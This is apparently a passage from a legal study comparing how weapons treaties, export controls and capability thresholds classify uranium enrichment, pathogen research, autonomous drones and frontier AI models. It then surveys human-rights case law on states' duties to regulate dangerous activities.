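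Intention is also difficult to establish when the maker, the seller and the user are different people. The chemical treaty can deal with this because it can apply to each holder separately. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make some inks and mustard gas, so a barrel of it may change its legal status when a printer sells it to an arms dealer. This approach works less well for software that a million people use at the same time, because the same program would be a weapon for one user and a word processor for another.

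### What the thing is designed to do

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states parties to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The Protocol does not define a weapon, and governments have written their own definitions. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006), a handbook for weapons reviewers from the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes several. Belgium's definition covers things designed to put people or equipment out of combat. Norway's covers anything "particularly suited for use in combat". A US Defense Department working group proposed defining weapons as things intended to injure, damage, destroy or disable. Australia's definition refers to instruments of combat and expressly includes targeting devices.

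These differences matter a good deal for software. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, separates decision-support systems, which advise people, from decision-making systems, which act without further human input. A system that selects a target and fires at it is plainly part of a weapon. A program that only ranks houses for an officer to bomb could well be a targeting device under the Australian definition. The American working group, however, limited weapon systems to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which a ranked list does not have. A reviewer who followed that definition would examine the bomb but not the program.

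The ICRC holds that a weapon's legality depends on how an army expects to use it on the battlefield as well as on its design, and that legal reviews should cover products a state buys off the shelf. An AI model that a company built for writing letters and computer code could therefore need a review when an army buys it for combat. The reviewers would need to consider only the model's normal or expected use.

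Article 36 applies only to states that are acquiring means of warfare. It imposes nothing on a company that builds a system for ordinary customers, or on a civilian university that alters a virus, even if the result could kill many people. States also neglect it. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries review new weapons, although more than 170 are parties to the Protocol. The United States, which is not a party, carries out reviews as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires them. Neural networks are hard to review, even for a conscientious reviewer, because their developers cannot always explain why they behave as they do.

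### What export lists mean by "specially designed"

Many of the lists that export officials use to classify individual parts and machines include the phrase "specially designed". The strictest definition comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which 35 governments coordinate their export controls on missiles and drones. Equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. Other entries on the regime's list use looser phrases. "Designed or modified" covers equipment that engineers have made fit for a missile but that also has other uses, and "usable in" covers anything suitable for a missile, such as a memory chip built to military specifications.

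American regulations have defined "specially designed" differently since 2013. An item can be specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that the list controls, and a part can qualify because it is for use in a controlled product. The regulations then exclude many of the things this would cover, including ordinary screws and bolts. They also exclude parts and software that a firm developed as general-purpose products, with no particular use in mind, but the firm must have documents from the time to prove it, so a component's legal status can depend on records made years earlier.

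"Specially designed" also leaves open what the thing is designed for. Under article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states may export equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing bomb-usable material only if international inspectors can monitor the material. This rule covers gas centrifuges, which are designed to enrich uranium, a lawful activity, and not to kill anyone. Their inclusion shows that governments think them dangerous enough to watch, but not whether a particular centrifuge belongs to a weapons programme.

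Listed products normally require an export licence but are not illegal. The lists also have little effect on a firm that builds something dangerous and doesn't export it. Governments know that the lists are incomplete, so many have added rules that take intended use into account. In the European Union, an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted product if it knows that the buyer intends to use it for weapons of mass destruction.

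### What the thing can do

Regulators can avoid having to judge intention by setting a capability threshold, so that a rule applies to any technology that can do a particular thing, whatever its purpose. The missile regime's strictest controls, for example, apply to complete missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. Such a limit is easy to check, but governments can change it when it becomes inconvenient. In 2020 the United States decided to treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive, which made it easier for American firms to sell large armed drones abroad.

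The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's capability to make a bomb, measured by how much uranium it had and how enriched it was, so the two sides did not have to agree about Iran's intentions. Iran said that its programme was peaceful, and the other governments did not believe it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the agreement limited Iran to uranium containing no more than 3.67 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Together with the other restrictions, this was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

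Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose AI model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations to train it. A common estimate of this figure is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, it would need 0.96 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold.

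The second model is unlikely to be much safer than the first. The amount of computation used in training is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as engineers learn to get the same performance with less. The Act therefore allows the developer of a model above the line to argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and allows the European Commission to designate a model below the line as posing one.

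OpenAI has a threshold based more directly on what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. Two days later it began releasing a version of the model that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

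The threshold therefore describes what the model could do without restrictions, but the danger to the public also depends on how well the model's refusals work and who can get round them. OpenAI, rather than a legislature, defined the threshold, applied it to its own product and decided what should follow.

A similar test exists for viruses. In May 2024 the US government adopted a policy on research that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause more serious disease or escape existing immunity, so that it might pose a significant threat to public health. The policy applied whether or not the scientists meant harm. A year later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Missile engineers can calculate a range, but scientists working with viruses often cannot tell in advance whether an experiment will cross the threshold. They may find out how well an altered virus spreads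 only by making it and infecting animals.

### How far the work has gone

Under article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The word "manufacture" seems to refer to a late stage of making a weapon. If it meant only assembling a finished bomb, a state could lawfully make every component and stop just before completing the assembly.

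The United States rejected that reading before the treaty was in force. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr, 2009) reprints a statement that William Foster, director of the American arms control agency, gave the Senate in July 1968. Foster said that no comprehensive definition was possible, but that facts showing that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. His examples were building a prototype and producing components "which could only have relevance" to a nuclear explosive. He also listed work that would not in itself be a breach if it was under international inspection, including enriching uranium, stockpiling bomb-usable material for a peaceful programme, and researching the properties of plutonium metal.

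These became known as the Foster criteria. Under them, whether a piece of work counts as "manufacture" depends on its purpose rather than its stage. They also allow a state to get very close to a weapon. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67 per cent takes roughly 70 per cent of the separation work needed to make it weapons-grade. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs, and is in good standing under the treaty. The physicist James Acton, in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), concluded that Foster would have permitted almost anything short of building a weapon if it was peaceful and under inspection. Acton also thought it impossible in practice to establish whether an intention is peaceful.

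Officials have tried to infer a state's intent from circumstances. As Kerr recounts, the US State Department concluded in 2005 that Iran had breached article II, citing nearly twenty years of secrecy, concealed purchasing networks and the lack of a sensible economic reason for the programme. Its list of warning signs also included security measures too heavy for a civilian site and a programme better suited to weapons than to energy. Some experts do not accept that a state's apparent intentions can prove a breach. The United States has also read the article more broadly than Foster's examples suggest. According to a statement in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, states must refrain from activities "designed to develop a nuclear weapons capability". That wording could cover a government that wants the option of a bomb but has not decided to build one.

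The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) says the open questions about the programme included research on high explosives and calculations of how neutrons behave in compressed material. In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, reported that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, but that the work had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. Such studies come earlier than either of Foster's examples, but they also fit his general statement if their purpose was a bomb.

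Inspectors are poorly placed to find work of this kind because their legal authority depends mostly on the presence of nuclear material, which calculations don't require. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2005 that the agency had no mandate "to look for every computer study on weaponization". A breach of the inspection rules also doesn't settle whether a state is developing a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* summarises a May 2025 agency report, which presented clear evidence that Iran had violated its inspection obligations but found no evidence of a current illicit programme.

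Under article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states promise never "to engage in any military preparations to use chemical weapons". This covers preparations for *use*, such as training troops to advance behind a gas attack, and not the laboratory work that comes years before. An army that rehearsed such attacks could breach the treaty before it had any gas. But the treaty allows soldiers to train in masks and protective suits so that they can survive someone else's attack, and the two exercises may look much alike.

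The Biological Weapons Convention does not list research among the activities it forbids. A British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but the list of banned activities in article I of the final treaty begins with "develop". The omission protects much ordinary medical research, since scientists cannot make a vaccine without studying the disease. It also means someone has to decide where research ends and development begins, and the treaty does not explain how.

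A Dutch court had to make a similar distinction in a dispute over bird flu. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air between them. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier said the work would help health officials recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. The Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal, because it contained technology for producing a listed pathogen. He applied under protest and received one.

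Export rules exempt "basic scientific research", which they define as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not directed at a practical aim. In 2013 the court held that Fouchier's work did not qualify, because making the virus airborne was a practical aim. An appeal court later annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, so it is a weak precedent, but it shows how much the meaning of "research" can vary. Fouchier's experiment was research in any ordinary sense, and the biological treaty probably allowed it because its purpose was peaceful. European export law was stricter, partly because it defines "development" to include "design research" and every other stage before serial production.

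For some technologies, a rule that applies only once the research is done comes too late, because there is hardly any separate production stage to regulate. Nuclear weapons research produces knowledge that still takes years and a great deal of money to turn into a bomb, whereas Fouchier's research produced the virus itself. Training an AI model is similar to Fouchier's work, because the system is finished when training stops and anyone who has the files can copy them cheaply.

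The European AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. However, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the computation threshold, which can happen during training. OpenAI's 2025 framework applied earlier, as the company promised to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

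### Four cases

The table applies each test to four examples. In the first, a state enriches uranium to 3.67 per cent for power stations, under inspection. In the second, a university makes a flu virus more transmissible to prepare a vaccine. The third is an air force's prototype of a small armed drone that chooses its own targets. The fourth is a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable available, which a company sells to the public and also supplies to a defence ministry. No weapons treaty in this comparison was written for drones or AI models, so some entries apply a treaty's test by analogy.

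| Test | Uranium enrichment | Pathogen research | Autonomous armed drone | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Weapon | Depends on the user |
| Design for harm (article 36) | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Weapon, needs review | Needs review if bought for combat; definitions differ |
| "Specially designed" (export control) | Centrifuges controlled | Virus controlled by name; basic research exempt | Controlled as military equipment | Probably released as general-purpose software |
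| Capability threshold | Within the 2015 limit for Iran | Over the 2024 US threshold if it could threaten public health | Under the missile regime's main limit | Over the EU computation threshold |
| "Manufacture" (Foster criteria) | No | No | Yes, as a prototype | No, unless a version is useful only in a weapon |
| "Military preparations" | No | No | Yes, once troops train to use it | Yes, if officers build it into plans of attack |
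| Beyond research? | Yes | Disputed: the experiment also makes the virus | Yes | Yes, once trained |

Only the drone gets nearly the same answer throughout. The exception is the missile regime, where it falls below the main threshold because it is small and carries little explosive. Gomes Beirão and Wouters point out that weapons can select targets autonomously without using AI, so the drone's status as a weapon does not depend on how sophisticated its software is. It is also probably the least dangerous of the four in the worst case, because one small drone might kill only a few people at a time, though thousands could kill many more.

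The altered virus is nearly the opposite case. Most of the tests clear it because the scientists mean well, but their intentions don't affect how infectious it is. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 closely resembled strains from about 1950, and many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, a peaceful activity caused a pandemic. A test of purpose would have cleared that activity, while a test of how easily the virus could spread and how few young people were immune to it might have given some warning.

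Enriched uranium can change category without any change in the centrifuges. If a state ran them for longer and reached 60 per cent, as Iran did from 2021, it would far exceed the limit in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and would find it much harder to claim a peaceful purpose. Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no percentage, so enriching to that level would be strong evidence of a breach but not a breach in itself.

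The tests give the most conflicting results for the AI model, because the results depend on which customer is using it. A version that the company supplies only for military purposes falls outside the European AI Act. It may also go without a weapons review if the defence ministry classifies it as office software that helps with planning. A program that recommends targets could therefore be covered by neither the Act nor a weapons review.

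### Does the right to life depend on the answer?

A technology can engage the right to life without being a weapon. The general duty to protect life in General Comment 36 covers all reasonably foreseeable threats, and the Human Rights Committee applies the same reasoning to things that are not weapons. In paragraph 16, for instance, it says that procedures for activities that may cause death, such as protocols for giving people new drugs, need a basis in law and effective institutional safeguards. A drug trial is meant to heal, but it needs safeguards because it might kill someone. Similarly, work at a flu laboratory could engage the right to life without anyone first proving that the virus was a biological weapon.

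The distinction also leaves gaps when lawyers rely on it too heavily. Gomes Beirão and Wouters describe a proposal by the San Francisco police to let remote-controlled robots kill in extreme circumstances. Article 36 of the Protocol would not require a review of such a robot, because policing is not warfare, even though the robot could kill people.

Without a distinction between weapons and general-purpose systems, the right to life might apply to nearly everything. Steel, fertiliser and computers have all helped people to kill, and a state cannot treat every chemistry department as a danger to life. But limiting the right to weapons would exclude the virus, which might kill millions, and include a hunting rifle. Requiring a reasonably foreseeable threat is a better limit, since a state can seldom foresee a particular danger to life in a chemistry course. This requirement is harder to apply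 to early research, where almost any result has a small chance of contributing to something terrible.

Classification still matters because developers and governments need to know whether the Committee's special paragraphs on weapons apply. A weapon's purpose also makes the danger easier to foresee, because the people who build a bomb already know how it would kill. With a general-purpose system, someone has to show how it would come to cause deaths, and through whose decisions. Purpose also affects whether a state can justify the risk, since a stockpile of nerve gas offers no benefit comparable to the vaccines that may come from a flu experiment.

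Capability tests are the most useful for deciding whether the right to life is engaged, because they come closest to measuring a threat to life. They show what a technology could do, but not how likely it is to do it. Still, once a regulator learns that a virus or a model has crossed a serious threshold, the government can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the danger. A result below the threshold proves much less, because the state is also responsible for dangers it should have known about, including those nobody thought to measure.

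## What must a state do about dangerous activities before anyone is harmed?

Much of the detailed law on hazards other than weapons comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention in 46 countries. Its judgments do not bind the Human Rights Committee, but the Committee cites several of them in the footnotes to General Comment 36. In 1998 the Court considered whether officials should have protected one family or one sick child. By 2012 it was considering whether officials had properly regulated a rubbish tip and a reservoir.

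### From a threatened family to a rubbish tip

The usual starting point is *Osman v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1998. Paul Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher, became obsessed with a teenage pupil, Ahmet Osman. The school told the police about his behaviour, and over the following months somebody broke windows at the family's home and damaged their car. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father. Ahmet and his mother argued that the police had received enough warnings to prevent the shootings.

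In Osman v United Kingdom, the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities breach the right to life if they knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes and did not take reasonable steps within their powers to avoid it. The judges rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count. They added that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, since human conduct is unpredictable and the police have to choose their priorities. The Osmans lost this part of their case because the judges found no point when the police should have known that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk.

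The *Osman* test works for stalkers and death threats but is poorly suited to a dangerous factory, because an industrial accident may involve no crime and nobody can identify the victims in advance except as people who live nearby.

In *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of a woman whose father, a catering assistant in the Royal Air Force, had been present at four nuclear tests at Christmas Island in 1957 and 1958. She was born in 1966, and doctors diagnosed her with leukaemia when she was about four. She survived, and later argued that Britain should have warned her parents about the radiation and monitored her health from infancy.

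The judges asked whether the state had done everything that could have been required of it to avoid putting her life at risk. They considered what officials could have known between 1966 and 1970. Records from the time indicated that radiation had not reached dangerous levels where ordinary servicemen were stationed, and nobody had established that irradiating a father causes leukaemia in his child. The state would have had to act only if a danger to her had appeared likely. All nine judges found no violation.

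*L.C.B.* is the closest the European Court has come to judging weapons testing, but the Court did not rule on the tests themselves. Britain had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for events after 13 January 1966, so the judges could not consider whether the military should have measured the radiation dose received by the applicant's father. The case does show that the duty to protect life can apply to a danger from the state's own programme, and that suspicion of a danger may not be enough for a breach. The applicant cited a British medical committee's 1947 statement that even the smallest doses of radiation have genetic effects, but this did not establish a likely danger to her.

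In 2002 the Court also relaxed the need for an identified victim. In *Mastromatteo v. Italy*, bank robbers, some of them prisoners on leave or serving their sentences outside prison, killed a man while escaping. The Court accepted that a state must protect society in general from dangerous prisoners, but found that Italy had taken enough care.

The leading case on hazardous activities is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2004. On 28 April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in the Ümraniye district of Istanbul. The refuse slid onto the slum below and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of the applicant. Nearly two years earlier, experts had reported to a local court that the tip had no means of preventing a methane explosion. Several councils tried to have the report set aside. Istanbul City Council also opposed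 a district mayor's request for the courts to close the tip temporarily.

The Court held that the duty to safeguard life applies to "any activity, whether public or not" that may put life at stake, and all the more to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. Turkey had argued that the right to life could not cover every accident, because then merely living near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory might amount to a violation. The Court treated everything Turkey had raised as relevant only to whether the state had breached this duty. That included how harmful the activity was, how uncertain the danger was, who was responsible and whether anyone had acted deliberately.

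This judgment is probably the best authority for saying that hazardous work can engage the right to life even when nobody intends harm and an accident may never happen. On the Court's reasoning, a munitions factory engages the right to life of the people next door, and the state can answer their claim by showing that it regulates the factory properly. However, the tip had already killed 39 people, so the judges did not need to decide whether an uncertain danger would have been enough by itself.

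The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights also distinguished between two duties. A state must have a working system of rules for dangerous activities, even when nobody is in immediate danger. It must also take urgent practical measures, and for this duty the Court used the language of *Osman*, asking whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk. The Court referred to "a number of persons living near" the tip and did not require anyone to have known which of them would die.

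A danger can also be "immediate" for years. The judges thought the danger had existed well before the experts reported it in May 1991, and it did not materialise until April 1993. They regarded it as immediate because the tip could have exploded at any point while it went on operating in the same way. This helps anyone worried about a badly run laboratory, but not when the danger cannot arise until somebody takes several further steps, as with most early research.

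### What the rules must cover

The state's regulations must suit the particular activity and the level of risk to human life. They must cover the activity's "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". The Court also set requirements for what happens around the activity and after a death. The table compares all these requirements with the failures at Ümraniye.

| What the European Court requires | What happened at Ümraniye |
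|---|---|
| Rules on licensing and setting up | The tip opened in the early 1970s in breach of technical standards |
| Rules on operation and security | The tip had no system for extracting methane, although national regulations of March 1991 required one |
| Supervision | No coherent system made those responsible act, and public bodies did not coordinate |
| Practical safety measures by everyone concerned | The city council failed to take the urgent measures needed |
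| Information for the public | The government could not show that anyone had told residents about the danger |
| Procedures for finding faults and errors | Experts found the fault, but the city council opposed a recommendation to bring the tip up to standard |
| Investigation after deaths, with penalties where justified | Inquiries began promptly, but two mayors received only suspended fines of about 9.70 euros |

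Two of these requirements apply before the dangerous activity begins, since a state licenses a plant before it opens. To that extent, the Court's list covers preparation in the ordinary sense. But the Court wrote the list for industrial sites, and it leaves open whether a state must license the research that comes before them.

Turkey had suitable regulations, including a ban on rubbish tips within 1,000 metres of housing, but it lost the case because officials did not apply them. To meet the duty, a state must enforce its regulations as well as pass them.

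The requirement to inform the public came from an earlier case, *Guerra v. Italy* (1998), about a fertiliser factory near the town of Manfredonia. The Court based the requirement on the right to private and family life in that case, and extended it to the right to life in *Öneryıldız*. A state that warns people of a danger must still take practical measures to protect them. The Court said that telling the residents of Ümraniye about the methane would not have excused the officials' failure to install equipment to remove it.

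The Court has also enforced this duty to inform in a case about weapons research. The applicant in *Roche v. the United Kingdom* (2005) was a former soldier who had taken part in mustard gas and nerve gas tests in the early 1960s at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory. The Court found that Britain had violated his right to private life by giving him no effective way to find out what risks he had run. The case concerned secrecy decades after the experiments, and the judges did not consider whether the military should have carried them out. But Roche did obtain a finding against a state over preparatory military work, which the Dutch nuclear complainants never did.

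The European Court of Human Rights does not always require a prosecution after a death. If someone dies through ordinary carelessness, compensation or disciplinary proceedings may be enough. But if officials fully realised the likely consequences of a dangerous activity and still did not use their powers, failing to prosecute anyone may itself violate the right to life, even if the family receives compensation. The Court reasoned that public authorities are often the only ones with enough knowledge to find out why something complicated went wrong.

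### Mudslides and a reservoir

In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights extended these duties to natural disasters. Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus, lies in a valley prone to mudslides. In August 1999 a mudslide badly damaged a dam that protected the town. The director of a state institute that monitored the mountains asked the regional authorities to repair the dam and set up an early warning system, but they did neither. In July 2000 mudslides struck the town over several days and killed eight people, including the first applicant's husband.

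Russia could not have stopped the mudslide, and the Court accepted that states have more freedom in dealing with natural events than with man-made hazards. It still found a violation because the danger was well known, the institute had described what was needed, and the authorities had no good explanation for doing nothing. The Court did not require the authorities to have predicted the mudslide's date or size.

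*Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, is closer to a claim about a danger that has not yet killed anyone. During exceptionally heavy rain on 7 August 2001, a water company released a large amount of water from its reservoir above part of Vladivostok to protect the dam. The river channel below was full of rubbish and vegetation, so the water flooded people's homes. Officials had known for some time that such a release would flood the area, but they had not cleared the channel and had let people build there.

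The applicants survived without physical injury, but the Court still found that Russia had violated the right to life of those whose lives the flood had endangered. It treated the reservoir as a dangerous industrial activity. It did not accept the rain as an excuse, because anyone operating a reservoir in a region with typhoons should expect to release water one day. The Court said that how much a state must do depends on where the threat comes from and how far the authorities can reduce it. The duty is therefore stricter for a technology that people have chosen to build than for the weather.

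### Complaining before the disaster

In each of these cases, something harmful had already happened before anyone complained, which makes it much easier for judges to call a risk real. *Osman*, *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva* followed deaths, and *Kolyadenko* followed a flood. The applicant in *L.C.B.* could not prove that radiation had made her ill, but she had suffered from a disease that could have killed her.

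The officials' duties began before the accident. Turkey was already in breach of its duty while the Ümraniye tip was operating without the necessary equipment, and that breach caused the explosion. A resident who had complained in 1992, relying on the experts' report, would have had a good case. The danger was just as real then, and since *Kolyadenko* a court could not dismiss such a complaint merely because nobody had died. However, the Court has not decided a right-to-life case quite like this.

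A claim is much weaker when a plant is working normally. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near the Mühleberg nuclear power station objected when the government extended its operating licence. They wanted a court to hear their objections, so their case concerned the right to a fair hearing. The European Court rejected it by twelve votes to eight because the residents had not shown that the station exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and "above all, imminent". One dissenting judge asked whether people had to be irradiated before they could seek a remedy. The question is fair, because a court that steps in only after a reactor accident can do little except award compensation.

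The European Court of Human Rights was more receptive in *Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2005), a case about a gold mine that used cyanide near the town of Bergama. Turkey's highest administrative court had annulled the mine's permit because of the danger to health and the environment, but the authorities later let the mine operate. The government called the danger hypothetical because it might take twenty to fifty years to materialise. The European Court still found a violation. It thought the mine was connected closely enough to residents' lives because a formal assessment had already identified the dangerous effects to which they were likely to be exposed.

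The judges decided *Taşkın* under the right to private and family life and saw no need to examine the right to life separately. Applicants with an early claim often do better under this right, because they can rely on their homes and health without proving that they might die. Article 17 of the Covenant also protects private and family life. The two cases show that a risk assessment matters a great deal in practice. The villagers near Bergama could point to a national court that had already accepted that a danger existed, while the residents of Mühleberg were asking the judges to accept this themselves.

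In January 2025 the Court went further under the right to life itself. *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* concerned an area near Naples where criminal groups had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. The Court found a violation without requiring the applicants to prove that the pollution had caused any particular illness, since they had lived for years in places where officials knew of the danger. The ruling makes early claims easier, but only for people already exposed to something harmful, and a virus still in a freezer has not exposed anyone.

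An early claim is therefore most likely to succeed when someone has identified a particular fault or harmful effect, it threatens a definable group of people, and the authorities could already reduce the danger. A general objection that the work is too dangerous to do at all will usually fail, even if it is correct.

### Private companies

Public authorities owned the rubbish tip, but private firms run most laboratories and factories. Under paragraphs 18 and 21 of General Comment 36, a state's duty to guard against foreseeable threats includes threats from these firms. In paragraph 22, the Human Rights Committee adds threats from foreign corporations that operate in the country.

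Paragraph 26 is weaker. In it, the Human Rights Committee writes only that states "should" take appropriate measures to address "general conditions in society" that may threaten life, such as pollution and frequent industrial accidents. The footnote on industrial accidents cites *Öneryıldız*. A government might argue from this that the Committee regards industrial safety as a matter of policy. But the two paragraphs overlap, and it would be odd if a known fault at one privately run plant fell outside the stricter duty in paragraph 21 merely because accidents are common across the industry.

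The Committee applied these duties to the state's regulation of private business in *Portillo Cáceres v. Paraguay* (2019). Large soya farms were spraying toxic chemicals near small farmers' homes. In January 2011 Rubén Portillo Cáceres, aged 26, fell ill and died, and other residents went to hospital with similar symptoms. A Paraguayan court found that public agencies had failed to enforce the rules on spraying, but the spraying continued.

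The Committee held that the spraying was a reasonably foreseeable threat to life and that Paraguay had violated article 6 by failing to control it. The finding covered both the man who died and the people who were poisoned but survived. No state agent did the spraying, and the farms were growing an ordinary crop.

The Paraguay case differs from *Brun*, the complaint about genetically modified maize in France, mainly in its evidence. Brun feared effects that nobody had observed, while the people in Paraguay were already ill and could show that the farms were breaking existing rules. The decision is strong authority for enforcing safety law against companies, but much weaker authority for claiming that a state should have banned a lawful activity before there was any sign of harm.

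The Committee cites a judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for its limit on disproportionate burdens, and that court had borrowed the idea from *Osman*. The Ümraniye case still illustrates the limit best. Turkey said the European Court of Human Rights was asking it to remove thousands of people from their homes and to move a huge rubbish tip overnight. The European Court agreed that it should not choose the government's policies, but pointed out that a gas-extraction system would have been effective without taking too much public money.

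The Court measured the burden by a precaution that would have worked, not by the most drastic one the government could think of. This approach is harder to apply to a technology whose danger can be removed only by stopping the work. None of these cases establishes when a state must do that. A government could more easily argue that stopping was disproportionate if the work had large benefits, and less easily if it had failed to require cheap safeguards that were available.

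The company owes no duty under the Covenant. Article 2 commits "each State Party" to respect and ensure the rights, and the complaints procedure allows complaints only against states. In its earlier General Comment No. 31, the Committee accepted that the Covenant's obligations bind states and do not apply directly between private persons. States could have agreed otherwise, and they have been negotiating a treaty on business and human rights since 2014. The United Nations Guiding Principles of 2011 set out a responsibility for companies to respect human rights, but they are not legally binding.

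The gap this leaves is limited, because a state protects life from companies mainly through licences, inspections, criminal law and compensation claims, all of which bind companies under domestic law. It matters most where a government does not want to regulate, because its citizens can then complain internationally about the government but not about the firm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) accordingly argues that states have a positive obligation under the right to life to regulate artificial intelligence.

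### People in other countries

Dangerous work in one country can kill people in another. Fallout from a reactor or a virus that escaped from a laboratory could do most of its damage abroad. A state owes human-rights duties to those people only if they are within its jurisdiction, and the main international bodies disagree about what jurisdiction means.

The Human Rights Committee interprets a state's jurisdiction broadly. In paragraph 63, it includes everyone over whose enjoyment of the right to life the state has "power or effective control". This covers people outside any territory the state controls if its military or other activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Paragraph 22 applies nearly the same test to activities on the state's own territory.

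The word "direct" limits this considerably, but the Committee does not define it. Radioactive dust that blows across a border directly affects the people who breathe it. If a laboratory publishes a method and a foreign terrorist uses it ten years later, the effect is much less direct, even if somebody foresaw it.

In *Yassin v. Canada* (2017), Palestinian villagers complained that companies registered in Canada were building homes in an Israeli settlement on their land. The Committee accepted that a state may have to prevent companies under its jurisdiction from impairing rights abroad, but it did not consider the complaint because it found the link to Canada too poorly substantiated. The Committee cites the decision among its authorities for paragraph 22.

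The Committee applied the broader test in a decision against Italy published in 2021. In October 2013 a boat carrying several hundred migrants sank in Malta's rescue zone in the Mediterranean, and more than 200 people died. Those on board had called the Italian rescue centre for help, and an Italian naval ship was nearby. The majority found that Italy's decisions had affected them directly and foreseeably, and that Italy had violated their right to life. Several members dissented, including Yuval Shany, who had been the rapporteur for General Comment 36. The people on the boat were in contact with Italian officials and depended on them, so the case does not show that the Committee would reach the same conclusion about strangers on another continent.

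Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about large construction projects that might damage the Caribbean Sea and harm the people who depend on it for their living. In Advisory Opinion OC-23/17, adopted in November 2017, the Court held that a person abroad is within a state's jurisdiction if an activity in the state's territory causes a violation of that person's rights and the state has effective control over the activity, even if it has no control over the person. The Court reasoned that only the state where the activity takes place can regulate it.

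OC-23/17 also sets out the state's duties in full. The state must regulate and supervise activities that could cause significant environmental damage, require impact assessments, prepare for emergencies and reduce any damage that occurs. It must notify and consult other states that could be harmed, and give people access to information, a say in decisions and access to the courts. Many of these duties resemble those in *Öneryıldız*, but OC-23/17 adds duties towards other states. The opinion is advisory, and it interprets the American Convention, which the United States and Canada have not ratified.

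The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted the same approach in *Sacchi v. Argentina* (2021), in which sixteen children complained that five states were doing too little about climate change. The committee held that a state has jurisdiction over children abroad when it controls the sources of emissions that contribute to reasonably foreseeable harm to those children. This applies even when many other states also contribute.

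The committee also accepted, for the purpose of deciding jurisdiction, that the children had shown real and significant harm to themselves. In *E.W.*, by contrast, none of the thousands of Dutch complainants counted as a victim, although the children could point to heatwaves, storms and illness that had already affected them. The children's complaint still failed because they had not first gone to court in the five countries.

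In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights refused to follow either body. Six young people in Portugal had complained about the greenhouse-gas emissions of 33 states. The Court held that they were within the jurisdiction of Portugal, where they lived, but not of the other 32 states. The case against Portugal failed because they had not used the Portuguese courts. Under the European Convention, a state has jurisdiction abroad mainly when it controls foreign territory or its agents have power over a person. Controlling a source of danger that affects someone's interests is not enough.

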